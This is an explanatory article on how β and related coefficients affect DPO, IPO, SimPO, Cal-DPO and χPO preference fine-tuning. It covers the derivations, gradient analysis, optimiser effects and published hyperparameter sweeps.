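# Hyperparameter sensitivity in DPO-family preference optimisation: β, target margins, calibration strength and how to sweep them

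## DPO, its relatives and the parts of a sweep

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one answer as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to score answers and then train the language model to earn high scores. DPO needs only a fixed file of pairs and a loss function that fits in a few lines of code. Variants such as IPO, SimPO and Cal-DPO soon followed, and together they make up the DPO family.

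Developers still use DPO. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nemotron 3, all from the second half of 2025, as models whose recipes include a DPO stage. Lambert also thinks labs with more engineering resources reach higher peak performance by other means. Anyone who runs DPO or a variant has to choose at least one coefficient, usually β, and the results depend on that choice.

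### Pairs, policies and KL divergence

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l (w for winner, l for loser). Researchers call the language model a policy, π, because it gives every possible answer y a probability π(y|x). The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. These use natural logarithms and are measured in nats. A 40-token answer might have a log-probability of −60 nats, or −1.5 nats per token on average.

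Training starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning, which is ordinary training on example answers. A frozen copy of that model serves as the reference policy, π_ref. For any answer, the implicit log-ratio

r = log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)

measures how far training has raised or lowered the answer's log-probability.

The KL divergence KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of r over answers that π itself generates. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. Estimating it requires fresh samples from the trained model, which DPO training never generates, so the achieved KL has to be measured separately, at a checkpoint or at the end of training. Rafailov and colleagues sum the divergence over all the tokens of an answer, while Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, reports it per token. For 200-token answers,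 the same model's KL would be about 200 times higher under the first convention.

### From a KL penalty to the DPO loss

The derivation begins with an assumption about the raters. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, supposes that each answer has a hidden reward R(x, y) and that the probability of a rater preferring y_w to y_l is

σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

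Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities.

RLHF looks for the policy that maximises average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference:

E[R(x, y)] − λ·KL(π‖π_ref).

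The objective includes a KL penalty because a learned reward model is reliable only on answers like those in its training data. The penalty's coefficient, λ, is the increase in expected reward needed to offset one additional nat of divergence from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues derive a loss on preference pairs from this objective as follows.

1. Divide the objective by −λ. Maximising it now means minimising the average of log[π / (π_ref·e^(R/λ))] over the policy's own answers.
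2. Let Z(x) be the sum of π_ref·e^(R/λ) over all possible answers, and divide by it to get a proper distribution, π_opt = π_ref·e^(R/λ)/Z(x). The quantity to minimise is then KL(π‖π_opt) − log Z(x), and it is smallest when π = π_opt.
3. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model. But the formula for π_opt can be solved for the reward: R = λ·log(π_opt/π_ref) + λ·log Z(x).
4. Put that into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both answers share a prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel, and the probability of the observed preference is σ(λ(r_w − r_l)), with r_w and r_l the log-ratios of the two answers under π_opt.
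5. Put the trainable policy in place of π_opt and minimise the negative log-probability of the labels.

The result is the DPO loss,

−log σ(βΔ), with Δ = r_w − r_l.

Δ is the margin, in nats. It starts at zero, because the policy and the reference are then the same model.

The last line deliberately switches from λ to β. Rafailov and colleagues write β for both, which is why people call β the KL coefficient, although the DPO loss contains no KL term. Kruzhilov distinguishes them by defining β as λ divided by a noise scale for the raters. Preference labels alone cannot separate λ from that noise scale. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses different values for the two coefficients in one experiment: 0.5 for the KL coefficient that shapes the sampling of answers and 0.05 for the coefficient inside the loss.

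### One pair in numbers

Suppose that partway through training the four log-probabilities for a pair look like this (the numbers are invented).

| Answer | Tokens | Reference | Trained policy | Log-ratio r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 40 | −60 | −62 | −2 |
| Rejected | 32 | −55 | −64 | −9 |

The margin is Δ = −2 − (−9) = 7 nats. At β = 0.1, βΔ is 0.7, σ(0.7) is 0.668, and the loss is −log 0.668 = 0.403. Before training, the loss was log 2, or 0.693. The code Lambert prints subtracts in a different order, taking the policy's gap between the answers (2) minus the reference's gap (−5), which also gives 7.

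Both answers have become less probable here, but the loss still fell because the rejected answer's log-probability dropped more than the preferred answer's. Log-ratios of 3 and −4 would have given the same loss.

### Five losses in one notation

Several members of the family differ only in the curve they apply to βΔ. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) write them all as g(βΔ), where g is a convex function, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. A logistic curve gives DPO, a square gives a form of IPO, and a hinge (a straight slope that ends at zero) gives SLiC. SimPO puts a different quantity in place of Δ, and Cal-DPO adds terms for each answer separately.

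The last column of the table shows the value of each loss for the pair above, using β = 2 and γ = 0.5 for SimPO and β = 0.1 for the others. The losses are on different scales, so a larger value does not mean a worse fit.

| Method | Loss for one pair | Where β enters | Worked pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βΔ) | Multiplies the margin | 0.403 |
| IPO | (Δ − 1/(2β))² | Sets the value the margin should reach, 1/(2β) | 4.00 |
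| SLiC, with a reference policy | max(0, 1 − βΔ) | Multiplies the margin; the loss is zero from Δ = 1/β on | 0.300 |
| SimPO | −log σ(βm − γ) | Multiplies m, the difference in log-probability per token | 0.513 |
| Cal-DPO | −log σ(Δ) + (r_w − 1/(2β))² + (r_l + 1/(2β))² | Sets the two targets ±1/(2β); absent from the logistic term | 65.0 |

IPO, or identity preference optimisation, uses a different objective, the probability that an answer beats an alternative minus a KL penalty, with no hidden reward in between. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the loss with the original symbol τ for the weight on the KL term, where the table has β. The version in the *Scaling Laws* paper, (βΔ − 1)², is a different loss. Its minimum is at 1/β instead of 1/(2β), and it has an extra factor of β². At β = 0.1, the original loss is lowest at a margin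 of 5 nats and the *Scaling Laws* version at 10. The worked pair has a margin of 7, which the original would shrink and the *Scaling Laws* version would widen. Anyone copying an IPO setting from a paper should check which formula the code uses.

β can be misread in a similar way in SLiC. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) applies the hinge loss to raw log-probabilities, with no reference policy in the loss, and adds a supervised term to keep the model near its starting point. It sets the hinge's margin to 1.0 and in places calls it β. Liu and colleagues rewrote the hinge with log-ratios and a multiplier equal to one over the margin. Raising "β" therefore requires more separation in *SLiC-HF* but less in Liu and colleagues' version.

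*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) drops the reference policy and divides each answer's log-probability by its length, on the grounds that average log-probability is roughly what guides generation. In the worked pair, m is −1.55 − (−2.00) = 0.45. Because m is typically a fraction of a nat, while Δ can be many nats, workable values of β are much larger than in DPO. Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5, with the target margin γ between 0.5 and 1.5. Comparing a SimPO β of 2 with a DPO β of 0.1 therefore doesn't show which model will stay closer to its starting point.

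Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) designed Cal-DPO to stop preferred answers from losing probability, which they had observed in DPO runs. Its two squared calibration terms pull r_w towards 1/(2β) and r_l towards −1/(2β), which are 5 and −5 at β = 0.1. In the worked pair, r_w is −2, so its calibration term contributes (−2 − 5)² = 49 of the total loss of 65.

### Runs, seeds and sweeps

During training, the optimiser adjusts the model's weights after each batch of pairs. The learning rate scales those adjustments. One epoch is one pass through all the pairs.

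Some parts of a run are random, such as the order of the data and, if the developer trains an adapter (a small set of added weights) instead of the whole model, the adapter's starting weights. The seed is the number that fixes them. Two runs with identical coefficients but different seeds produce different models with different scores, and the run-to-run standard deviation, s, measures the spread of those scores. Kruzhilov, for example, plots the mean of four or five seeds with a band of one standard deviation around it. Fixing the seed does not always make a run exactly repeatable, because the hardware can introduce small numerical differences.

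A sweep is a set of runs that differ in one or more coefficients, and the number of runs grows fast. The original DPO paper compared several algorithms in 22 runs, with four values of β (0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5). The *Scaling Laws* paper crossed seven values of β with three losses and three model sizes, for 63 combinations. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) used at least six values of β and four learning rates, which is at least 24 combinations for each method on each task, not counting any repeats with new seeds.

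### Judged win rates

Most scores in these sweeps are judged win rates, meaning the share of prompts on which a judge model picks the trained model's answer over a baseline's. AlpacaEval 2, a common benchmark, has 805 prompts and uses GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge. Judge models tend to pick longer answers, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate that adjusts for this. The adjustment can be large. It raised the win rate of Meng and colleagues' best SimPO model from 65.9% to 72.4%.

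A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline and the judge. Zhao and colleagues measured win rates against human-written summaries, using a ranking model trained on human preferences as the judge. The judge's prompt can also change the result. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare summaries from DPO with summaries from a model trained by PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 47% of the time under a plain prompt and 54% under a prompt that also asked about concision. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time, so they favoured DPO while GPT-4 with the plain prompt favoured PPO.

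### Why the tuning matters

Papers that introduce a new loss usually include a table in which it outperforms the others. On one Mistral 7B setup, Meng and colleagues report length-controlled win rates of 21.5% for SimPO, 15.1% for DPO and 11.8% for IPO. These results rank the losses only at the coefficients used in those runs. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned every method on a common grid, the advantages reported earlier often disappeared, and the other methods did about as well as DPO or worse. The remaining differences depended mainly on whether a loss compares the two answers with each other or scores each on its own.

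That does not prove that the earlier comparisons were unfair to DPO. Meng and colleagues wrote that tuning is crucial for every method they tested. But a six-point gap is hard to interpret without knowing which settings were tried for each method, and baselines are often tuned less thoroughly. In the original DPO paper, the proposed method was the one that got little tuning. Rafailov and colleagues barely tuned β for summarisation and warned that their results might understate DPO's performance.

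The usual rule, which Lambert also teaches, is that a large β keeps the policy near the reference and a small β lets it move further away. Kruzhilov, holding the learning rate fixed, found that a very small β also left the policy close to the reference, because the policy had hardly trained. A β that safely kept one model close to its reference may not do so at another learning rate.

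## What β does during training

The usual rule for β comes from the formula for the optimal policy, which describes a policy trained to convergence on unlimited data. Actual runs stop after a few passes through a fixed set of preference pairs, often far short of the optimum, and β also affects how close the policy gets in that time.

### The margin that training aims for

Suppose raters prefer y_w to y_l with probability p, and the data contain very many labels for this one pair. The average DPO loss is then

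−p·log σ(βΔ) − (1 − p)·log σ(−βΔ).

If the chosen response is preferred with probability p, the expected DPO loss is lowest where σ(βΔ) = p, so the margin Δ that minimises it is log(p/(1 − p))/β. For a 73% preference the logarithm is about 1, so this margin is 10 nats at β = 0.1, 100 nats at β = 0.01 and 1,000 nats at β = 0.001. With a smaller β, the policy has to move further to express the same preference. *Scaling Laws* (Rafailov et al.) relies on this relation when it treats seven values of β as seven KL budgets.

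The target also depends on the raters' noise scale, s_a in Kruzhilov's definition β = λ/s_a. Raters pick y_w with probability σ((R_w − R_l)/s_a), and at the optimum the reward gap equals λΔ, so the probability becomes σ(λΔ/s_a). With λ = 0.1, doubling s_a from 1 to 2 cuts β from 0.1 to 0.05 and raises the margin for a 73% preference from 10 to 20 nats. The margin doubles because noisier raters would reach 73% agreement only on a pair with twice the reward gap.

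The formula gives the policy that training would eventually reach, but not how long it would take to get there. At β = 0.001, that policy may be 1,000 nats from the starting point, and training may cover only 30 of them before the run ends.

### Two roles in one gradient

The DPO loss for one pair is log(1 + e^(−βΔ)), and its slope with respect to the margin is

−β·e^(−βΔ)/(1 + e^(−βΔ)) = −β·σ(−βΔ).

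β appears twice. Inside the sigmoid it sets how soon a pair saturates, meaning that its gradient fades because the margin is already large. The sigmoid factor starts at 1/2 for every β. It falls to 0.1 at a margin of 22 nats when β = 0.1, and only at 220 nats when β = 0.01. In front of the sigmoid, β multiplies the size of every update. Under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the plainest optimiser, each step is the learning rate times the gradient. Cutting β tenfold therefore slows the start of training exactly as much as cutting the learning rate tenfold.

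The worked pair from the previous section, with a margin of 7 nats, shows both effects. At β = 0.1, the slope has fallen from 0.05 at the start to 0.033. At β = 0.01, it has fallen only from 0.005 to 0.0048, so the pair is almost unsaturated, but the slope is about a seventh of its value at β = 0.1.

Kruzhilov checked the front factor by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter chat model, on HelpSteer3, a set of about 36,000 human-labelled preference pairs. The runs used SGD with a learning rate of 0.0002 and batches of 24 pairs. At the first logged step, the average absolute gradient was 4.12 × 10⁻⁶ at β = 0.0005 and 1.64 × 10⁻⁵ at β = 0.002. Dividing each gradient by its β gives 0.00823 and 0.00822. This ratio stayed constant to within about 2% up to β = 0.01.

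β affects the step size differently in other DPO-family methods. The table gives the absolute slope at a margin of zero, where training begins.

| Loss | Slope at the start | At β = 0.1 | If β halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β/2 | 0.05 | Halves |
| SLiC, with a reference policy | β | 0.1 | Halves |
| IPO, original form | 1/β | 10 | Doubles |
| IPO, *Scaling Laws* form | 2β | 0.2 | Halves |

In the original IPO loss, a smaller β makes the initial gradient larger, the reverse of DPO, because it moves the target margin further away and the gradient of a squared loss grows with distance from the target. At β = 0.1, IPO's first gradient is 200 times DPO's, so switching from DPO to IPO under SGD with the same learning rate makes the first update 200 times larger. SimPO follows DPO's pattern, and its loss has a slope of −β·σ(γ − βm) with respect to its per-token margin m.

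### Dead zone, peak and decline

In Kruzhilov's five-seed comparison on HelpSteer3, the policy's final KL divergence from the reference was 0.83 nats per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, which fits the usual rule that a higher β keeps the policy closer to the reference. Below 0.002 the trend reversed, and the KL fell to 0.35 at β = 0.001 and 0.04 at β = 0.0005.

To explain this, Kruzhilov introduces a stopping tolerance, τ, and counts a pair as finished once its slope falls below τ. The tolerance stands in for everything that ends a run in practice, including noise from random batches, a shrinking learning rate and a limited number of steps. (IPO papers use the same letter for the KL weight, which is unrelated.) Setting β·σ(−βΔ) equal to τ and solving for the margin gives

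Δ* = (1/β)·log(β/τ − 1).

The slope is steepest at the start, where it equals β/2. If β is at most 2τ, this slope does not exceed the tolerance, and by the formula the policy never leaves the reference. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. As β increases above it, Δ* rises to a maximum at β ≈ 4.6τ, then declines roughly as log(β/τ)/β. Setting the derivative to zero gives the location of the maximum: with v = β/τ − 1, the condition is log v = 1 + 1/v, so v ≈ 3.59.

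With τ = 0.0006, the dead zone ends at β = 0.0012 and the peak is at about 0.00275. The next table compares the formula with Kruzhilov's denser sweep of the same setup. The measurements come from the epoch with the best validation score.

| β | Δ* from the formula (nats) | Measured mean margin (nats) | KL per token | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 16.2 | 0.04 | 4 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 28.1 | 0.35 | 4 |
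| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 | 4 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75.1 | 0.54 | 4 |
| 0.02 | 174 | 45.4 | 0.29 | 2 |
| 0.075 | 64 | 21.9 | 0.07 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 51 | not run | not run | 0 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 12.3 | 0.01 | 1 |

The formula correctly predicts a rise, a peak and a long decline, but it is much less accurate about the size of the margins. At the peak, the mean margin was a third of the predicted value, while the top 5% of validation pairs had margins above about 700 nats, well past the predicted stopping point. The formula describes a single pair, and real pairs differ in how easily the model can separate them. The fit is also limited evidence for the formula, because Kruzhilov estimated τ from the same sweep. The location of the peak gave 0.00060 and the shape of the margin curve gave 0.00064. Kruzhilov treats this agreement as an internal consistency check. A sweep at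 a second learning rate, with τ predicted in advance, would be a stronger test.

"Dead zone" is also too strong a name. At β = 0.001 the formula gives no movement, yet the policy moved 0.35 nats per token, further than at β = 0.02. A rough calculation suggests that the runs with the smallest β were too short. While the sigmoid factor is near 1/2, the mean margin grows by about η·g²·β/2 per step, where η is the learning rate and g is the size of the batch-averaged margin's gradient with respect to the weights. Kruzhilov reports a g of about 250 at the start, and learning rates that add up to 0.908 over the 9,078 steps. This gives a mean margin of 28 nats at β = 0.001 and 14 at β = 0.0005, close to the measured 28.1 and 16.2. The match is partly luck, because the calculation uses the starting value of g, which grows during training. Still, it suggests that training was slow and that more steps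 or a higher learning rate would probably have been enough to fix this.

For most users the decline matters more than the dead zone. DPO runs usually use a β between 0.01 and 0.2, and in this sweep that whole range lies above the peak, where the textbook direction holds. But in Kruzhilov's model τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so halving the learning rate would double the β at which the peak occurs. A β well above the peak at one learning rate could therefore be near or below it at a much lower one. The evidence so far comes from adapters trained on models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters, and only the HelpSteer3 sweep is dense enough to show the full curve.

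### Why AdamW usually hides the effect

Most developers train language models with AdamW instead of plain SGD. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If β halves, the gradient and the estimate both halve, and the step stays the same. Kruzhilov writes the step as

−η·m/(√v + ε/β),

where m and v are running averages of the gradient and its square with the factor β taken out, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. PyTorch, the standard software library, sets ε to 10⁻⁸. As long as ε/β is tiny compared with √v, β cancels. When β falls to ε/√v, the step is half its full size, and well below that value the step shrinks in proportion to β, as it does under SGD.

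Kruzhilov estimated that half-size point from training logs. At the start of training, it was about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen3-4B on the UltraFeedback preference dataset and 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for Mamba-2 on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. It fell by a factor of ten or more as the gradients grew. A β of 0.01 is at least 900 times higher than either starting value, which explains why people who use AdamW with ordinary settings rarely notice the coupling. Raising ε or clipping the gradients raises the half-size point.

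The coupling did appear in AdamW runs with extremely small β. On UltraFeedback, policies trained with β at or below 10⁻⁶ stayed near the reference for six epochs, with their loss close to log 2, while a policy trained at β = 0.001 clearly learned. The threshold formula doesn't fully explain this. It predicts that the run at β = 10⁻⁶ should have started with steps about 60% of full size, which seems too large to leave a policy almost where it began. The formula's use of a root-mean-square gradient may explain part of the gap, since most weights have gradients well below that value.

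AdamW cancels only the factor that all pairs share. Each pair's own sigmoid factor, σ(−βΔ), remains, so β still determines which pairs dominate a batch's gradient once their margins start to differ.

### Separating the two roles

The front factor disappears if the loss is divided by β. Kruzhilov first subtracts log 2, so that the loss starts at zero, and then divides. The result is the centered-softplus loss:

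(1/β)·log((1 + e^(−βΔ))/2).

Its slope is −σ(−βΔ), which starts at −1/2 whatever β is. For the worked pair at β = 0.1, the loss is (0.403 − 0.693)/0.1, or −2.90. By the same stopping argument, Δ* = (1/β)·log((1 − τ)/τ), with τ on the scale of the new slope. Δ* falls steadily as β rises, with no dead zone or peak. β controls saturation, and the learning rate alone sets the initial speed. Loss curves from runs with different β also become easier to compare, whereas DPO loss values are not comparable across β.

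As β approaches zero, the new loss approaches −Δ/2, which is linear in Δ. Its gradient with respect to the margin therefore doesn't shrink as the margin grows, and only the optimiser and the length of the run limit how far the policy moves. In Kruzhilov's AdamW runs on HelpSteer3, training was less stable at β = 0 than at any positive value tested.

Switching from DPO to centered softplus doesn't change the optimum, because for any positive β the new loss only subtracts a constant from the DPO loss and divides by another. Under SGD, a centered-softplus run with learning rate βη should take the same steps as a DPO run with learning rate η. Kruzhilov tested this on HelpSteer3 at β = 0.01 with eight paired seeds. The length-controlled win rates were 55.5% for centered softplus and 54.7% for DPO (p = 0.63). Eight seeds are too few to rule out a small difference, but there is no theoretical reason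 to expect one, and Kruzhilov claims no advantage over a DPO run with a retuned learning rate. For someone who already uses AdamW at β = 0.1, the new loss should change the training steps very little.

### Why papers disagree about a large β

A larger β means more alignment pressure in *SP²DPO* (2026) but more restraint in *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024). *SP²DPO* sets β separately for each preference pair, based on a language model's analysis of that pair. It describes a larger β as enforcing stronger updates and a smaller β as anchoring the policy more tightly to the reference. In *(N,K)-Puzzle*, a small test bed for training methods, DPO needed a larger β to train stably and overfit less.

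The gradient allows β to act as both pressure and restraint. The size of the slope, β·σ(−βΔ), increases with β while βΔ is below about 1.28 and decreases with β above that. At β = 0.1, the change happens at a margin of 12.8 nats. Every margin is near zero early in training, so a larger β gives a steeper slope on every pair. Later, a larger β makes the slope flatten sooner on pairs that the policy already separates well. Researchers will therefore see pressure in early steps or undertrained runs, and mostly restraint at the end of long runs.

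Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, found the same split within a single batch when they analysed SimPO. Ignoring the target margin, raising β from 5 to 10 increases the slope from 4.6 to 9.9 for a misranked pair with a per-token margin of −0.5, but cuts it from 0.38 to 0.07 for a correctly ranked pair with a margin of +0.5. Fan and colleagues conclude that β acts as a filter, concentrating training on misranked pairs and dropping those that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. The net effect of raising β therefore depends on how many pairs of each kind the dataset contains.

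Interpreting β as pressure fits *SP^2DPO* better than ordinary DPO. In *SP^2DPO* each pair has its own β, so a pair with twice the β starts with twice the weight in the batch, and AdamW can't cancel that difference between pairs. In ordinary DPO, where the whole dataset shares one β, a smaller β anchors the policy more tightly only at values below Kruzhilov's peak.

Some disagreements are purely about notation. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes the IPO objective with a penalty of (1/β)·KL, so a larger β means a weaker penalty. A reader who follows another paper's advice to "increase β for more regularisation" while using this formula will weaken the regularisation.

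### Whether β can enforce the KL constraint at all

The textbook rule also applies only when the best margin is finite. When p = 1, the margin Δ = log(p/(1 − p))/β is infinite for every β. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) based their objection to DPO on this case in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If raters always prefer y_w to y_l, the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model must be infinite, and the optimal policy gives y_l zero probability however large the KL penalty is.

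Raters are rarely unanimous about a pair, but preference datasets often make them look that way. If 80% of raters would choose y_w, three independent raters will all choose it 51% of the time, and a single label always looks unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this apparent unanimity makes overfitting a practical danger for language models, where the possible prompts and answers vastly outnumber the labels.

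Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds scale, which has no upper limit. On that scale, moving a preference from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as moving it from 50% to 91%. RLHF uses the same scale, but they think its separate reward model offers some protection. Developers regularise that model, so it underfits and returns finite rewards, which keeps the policy closer to the reference. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. IPO's objective uses the preference probability, which can't exceed 1, so its target margin stays finite even when every label agrees.

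The main reply comes from the *Scaling Laws* experiments, where Rafailov and colleagues found that the KL at the end of training clearly depended on β for DPO, IPO and SLiC. An infinite optimum does little harm if training ends long before the policy gets near it, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues themselves name early stopping as a partial remedy. Shared weights probably help too, since conflicting labels on similar pairs pull the model in opposite directions. But these restraints come from the length of the run and the structure of the model, and β affects them only through the gradient, so we shouldn't expect a run five times longer at the same β to end at the same KL.

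Rafailov and colleagues did find that IPO reached lower KL than DPO at the same β and was less prone to decline with further training, which supports part of the objection. Some of that difference follows from the formulas. At βΔ = 1, where their version of IPO has its minimum, DPO's sigmoid factor is still 0.27, more than half its starting value, so DPO continues to increase Δ. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, 2024) compared a range of such losses in a controlled setting and found similar trade-offs between regularisation and performance, with the best coefficients differing from loss to loss. If that holds generally, a larger β could give DPO much of the extra regularisation that IPO appears to provide at a given β.

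*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO's loss, like DPO's, constrains only the difference between the two log-ratios. At β = 0.1, log-ratios of −2 and −7 meet IPO's target margin of 5 nats exactly. Log-ratios of −50 and −55 also meet it, even though the policy then almost never produces either answer. The loss doesn't limit which other outputs gain the lost probability.

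Rafailov and colleagues give a minimal example with three possible answers. The data contain two conflicting labels, one ranking the first answer above the second and the other ranking it below. A policy that splits its probability evenly between these two answers minimises the DPO loss, and so does one that puts all its probability on the third answer, which no rater has seen. Changing β makes no difference, because β multiplies a margin that is zero in both cases. They also trained a small recurrent network on a single preference in an artificial environment, and DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

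### Replacing the KL penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL divergence is itself too weak a penalty. Preference data are informative only about answers that the reference policy produces fairly often. The learned reward may be badly wrong for rare answers, yet the KL-optimal policy can multiply an answer's probability by up to about e^(R/β), where R is the largest possible reward.

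Suppose R = 1, β = 0.1, and the reference gives a particular bad answer once in 100,000 tries. If that answer mistakenly earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, the KL-optimal policy gives it 18% of the time.

Huang and colleagues' remedy, χPO, adds a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the probability ratio π/π_ref instead of its logarithm. This caps the multiplication at roughly 1 + R/β, or 11 in the example, so the bad answer would appear about 9 times in 100,000. χPO needs only a small change to DPO's code. It replaces each log-ratio r with r + e^r and clips the resulting difference between the two answers.

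The extra term separates pairs that have the same loss under DPO, such as a pair with log-ratios of 3 and −4 and the worked pair, with −2 and −9. At β = 0.1, ignoring the clipping, χPO lowers the loss for the first pair from 0.403 to 0.065, because e³ adds 20 to the margin. Little loss remains once the preferred answer is 20 times as likely as under the reference. For the worked pair, the loss hardly changes, at 0.399. The new term therefore has almost no effect when both answers are losing probability, which is common in DPO training.

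Huang and colleagues prove that χPO competes with any policy whose answers the reference covers well, whereas DPO's guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. They also construct an example in which χPO does well with a suitable β, while DPO either overfits or stays too close to the reference at every β. Adding a supervised term to DPO, another popular fix, doesn't give the same guarantee for language models. The proofs assume that raters' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the network can represent the optimal policy and that its implicit rewards stay within a known range.

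χPO still has a β to tune. The best value depends on how well the reference covers the policy that one hopes to match, which nobody knows in advance, and Huang and colleagues write that it is unclear how to choose it from the data.

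## How results changed with β in published sweeps

Since theory doesn't supply a value for β, researchers try several and compare the trained models. In published sweeps of the DPO loss, the best value has ranged from 0.003 to 5. Much of that spread probably comes from other differences between the runs, especially the learning rate and the quality of the preference labels.

### Win rate rises and then falls

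In *Scaling Laws* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. Every run made one pass through about 92,000 preference pairs at the same learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset on 256 held-out prompts. The exact position of any peak is uncertain, because a win rate near 50% on 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points and the experimental details don't give the number of seeds.

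Overall, as β fell and the achieved KL rose, the win rate climbed to a peak and then declined for DPO, IPO and SLiC. The 1B model reached much higher KL than the larger models at the same β, and its win rate began to decline almost at once. The 6.9B model's win rate declined less, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. DPO and SLiC produced a similar rise and fall when Rafailov and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

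The win rate was fitted with a formula that earlier work on RLHF had used for reward, d·(a − b·log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d did about as well. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as KL grows, but they don't determine the exact shape of the curve.

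The decline also appeared within single runs. Runs with a low β, and so a loose constraint, reached their best win rate about a quarter of the way through the epoch, then got worse while their KL continued to rise. With batches of 128 pairs, an epoch takes about 720 steps, so these runs peaked at about step 180, soon after the 150-step learning-rate warmup ended. A sweep that scores only final checkpoints will therefore tend to favour a larger β than one that also allows early stopping.

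These runs used RMSProp, which, like AdamW, largely cancels β's effect on step size. The humps therefore mainly reflect how soon pairs saturated.

When β was large and the KL budget therefore tight, an answer's length explained more of its log-ratio at every model size. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model kept close to the reference relies more on simple features such as length. Adding a length penalty to the 2.8B model's loss changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but didn't remove the decline in win rate.

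### The best β in six setups

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested whether the best β carries over from one model or task to another. They tuned eight losses on summarisation, chat and mathematics, usually with up to four learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. The Llama and Mistral runs lasted one epoch and used full batches of 128 pairs. All the experiments together took about 651 GPU-days.

The table gives the best β for five of the losses, with the best learning rate in brackets in units of 10⁻⁷. The ORPO loss compares the odds, p/(1 − p), of the two answers, where p is an answer's length-normalised probability. It originally had no β, so Gorbatovski and colleagues added one.

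| Loss | Llama 3B, summaries | Llama 3B, chat | Llama 8B, chat | Mistral 7B, chat | Qwen 7B, maths | Qwen 14B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 (7) | 0.01 (10) | 0.003 (10) | 0.005 (3) | 0.1 (5) | 0.05 (3) |
| IPO | 0.005 (10) | 0.001 (7) | 0.001 (10) | 0.001 (3) | 0.05 (10) | 0.005 (3) |
| SimPO | 0.5 (3) | 1 (7) | 1 (6) | 2 (3) | 20 (3) | 20 (3) |
| ORPO | 0.5 (3) | 0.2 (5) | 0.5 (5) | 0.7 (3) | 0.001 (3) | 0.005 (3) |
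| Cal-DPO | 0.00003 (3) | 0.0003 (5) | 0.0003 (3) | 0.0005 (3) | 0.0003 (10) | 0.00001 (3) |

DPO's usual default of β = 0.1 was best in only one of the six setups. On Llama 8B chat, the best value was about 0.003. With the same 3B model, the best β was 0.05 for summaries and 0.01 for chat. SimPO's best values for chat and summaries were between 0.5 and 2, near or below the range that Meng and colleagues recommend. On mathematics, its best value was 20, the largest in the grid, so the true optimum may be higher.

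SimPO's best β was at least ten times higher on mathematics than on chat, while ORPO's was at least forty times lower. SimPO's change didn't predict ORPO's, even though both losses use length-normalised probabilities, and a rule such as "mathematics needs more regularisation" doesn't fit both results. A β chosen for one loss on one task may be a poor starting point for a sweep on another task.

These optima are approximate. The DPO grid for Llama jumped from 0.01 to 0.05, so when 0.01 scored best, the true optimum could be anywhere from about 0.005 to 0.05. Several of the best learning rates were also at the edge of the range tested. The reported mathematics scores are averages over four seeds, but Gorbatovski and colleagues describe those seeds as part of evaluation, so they don't show how much results would vary between training runs.

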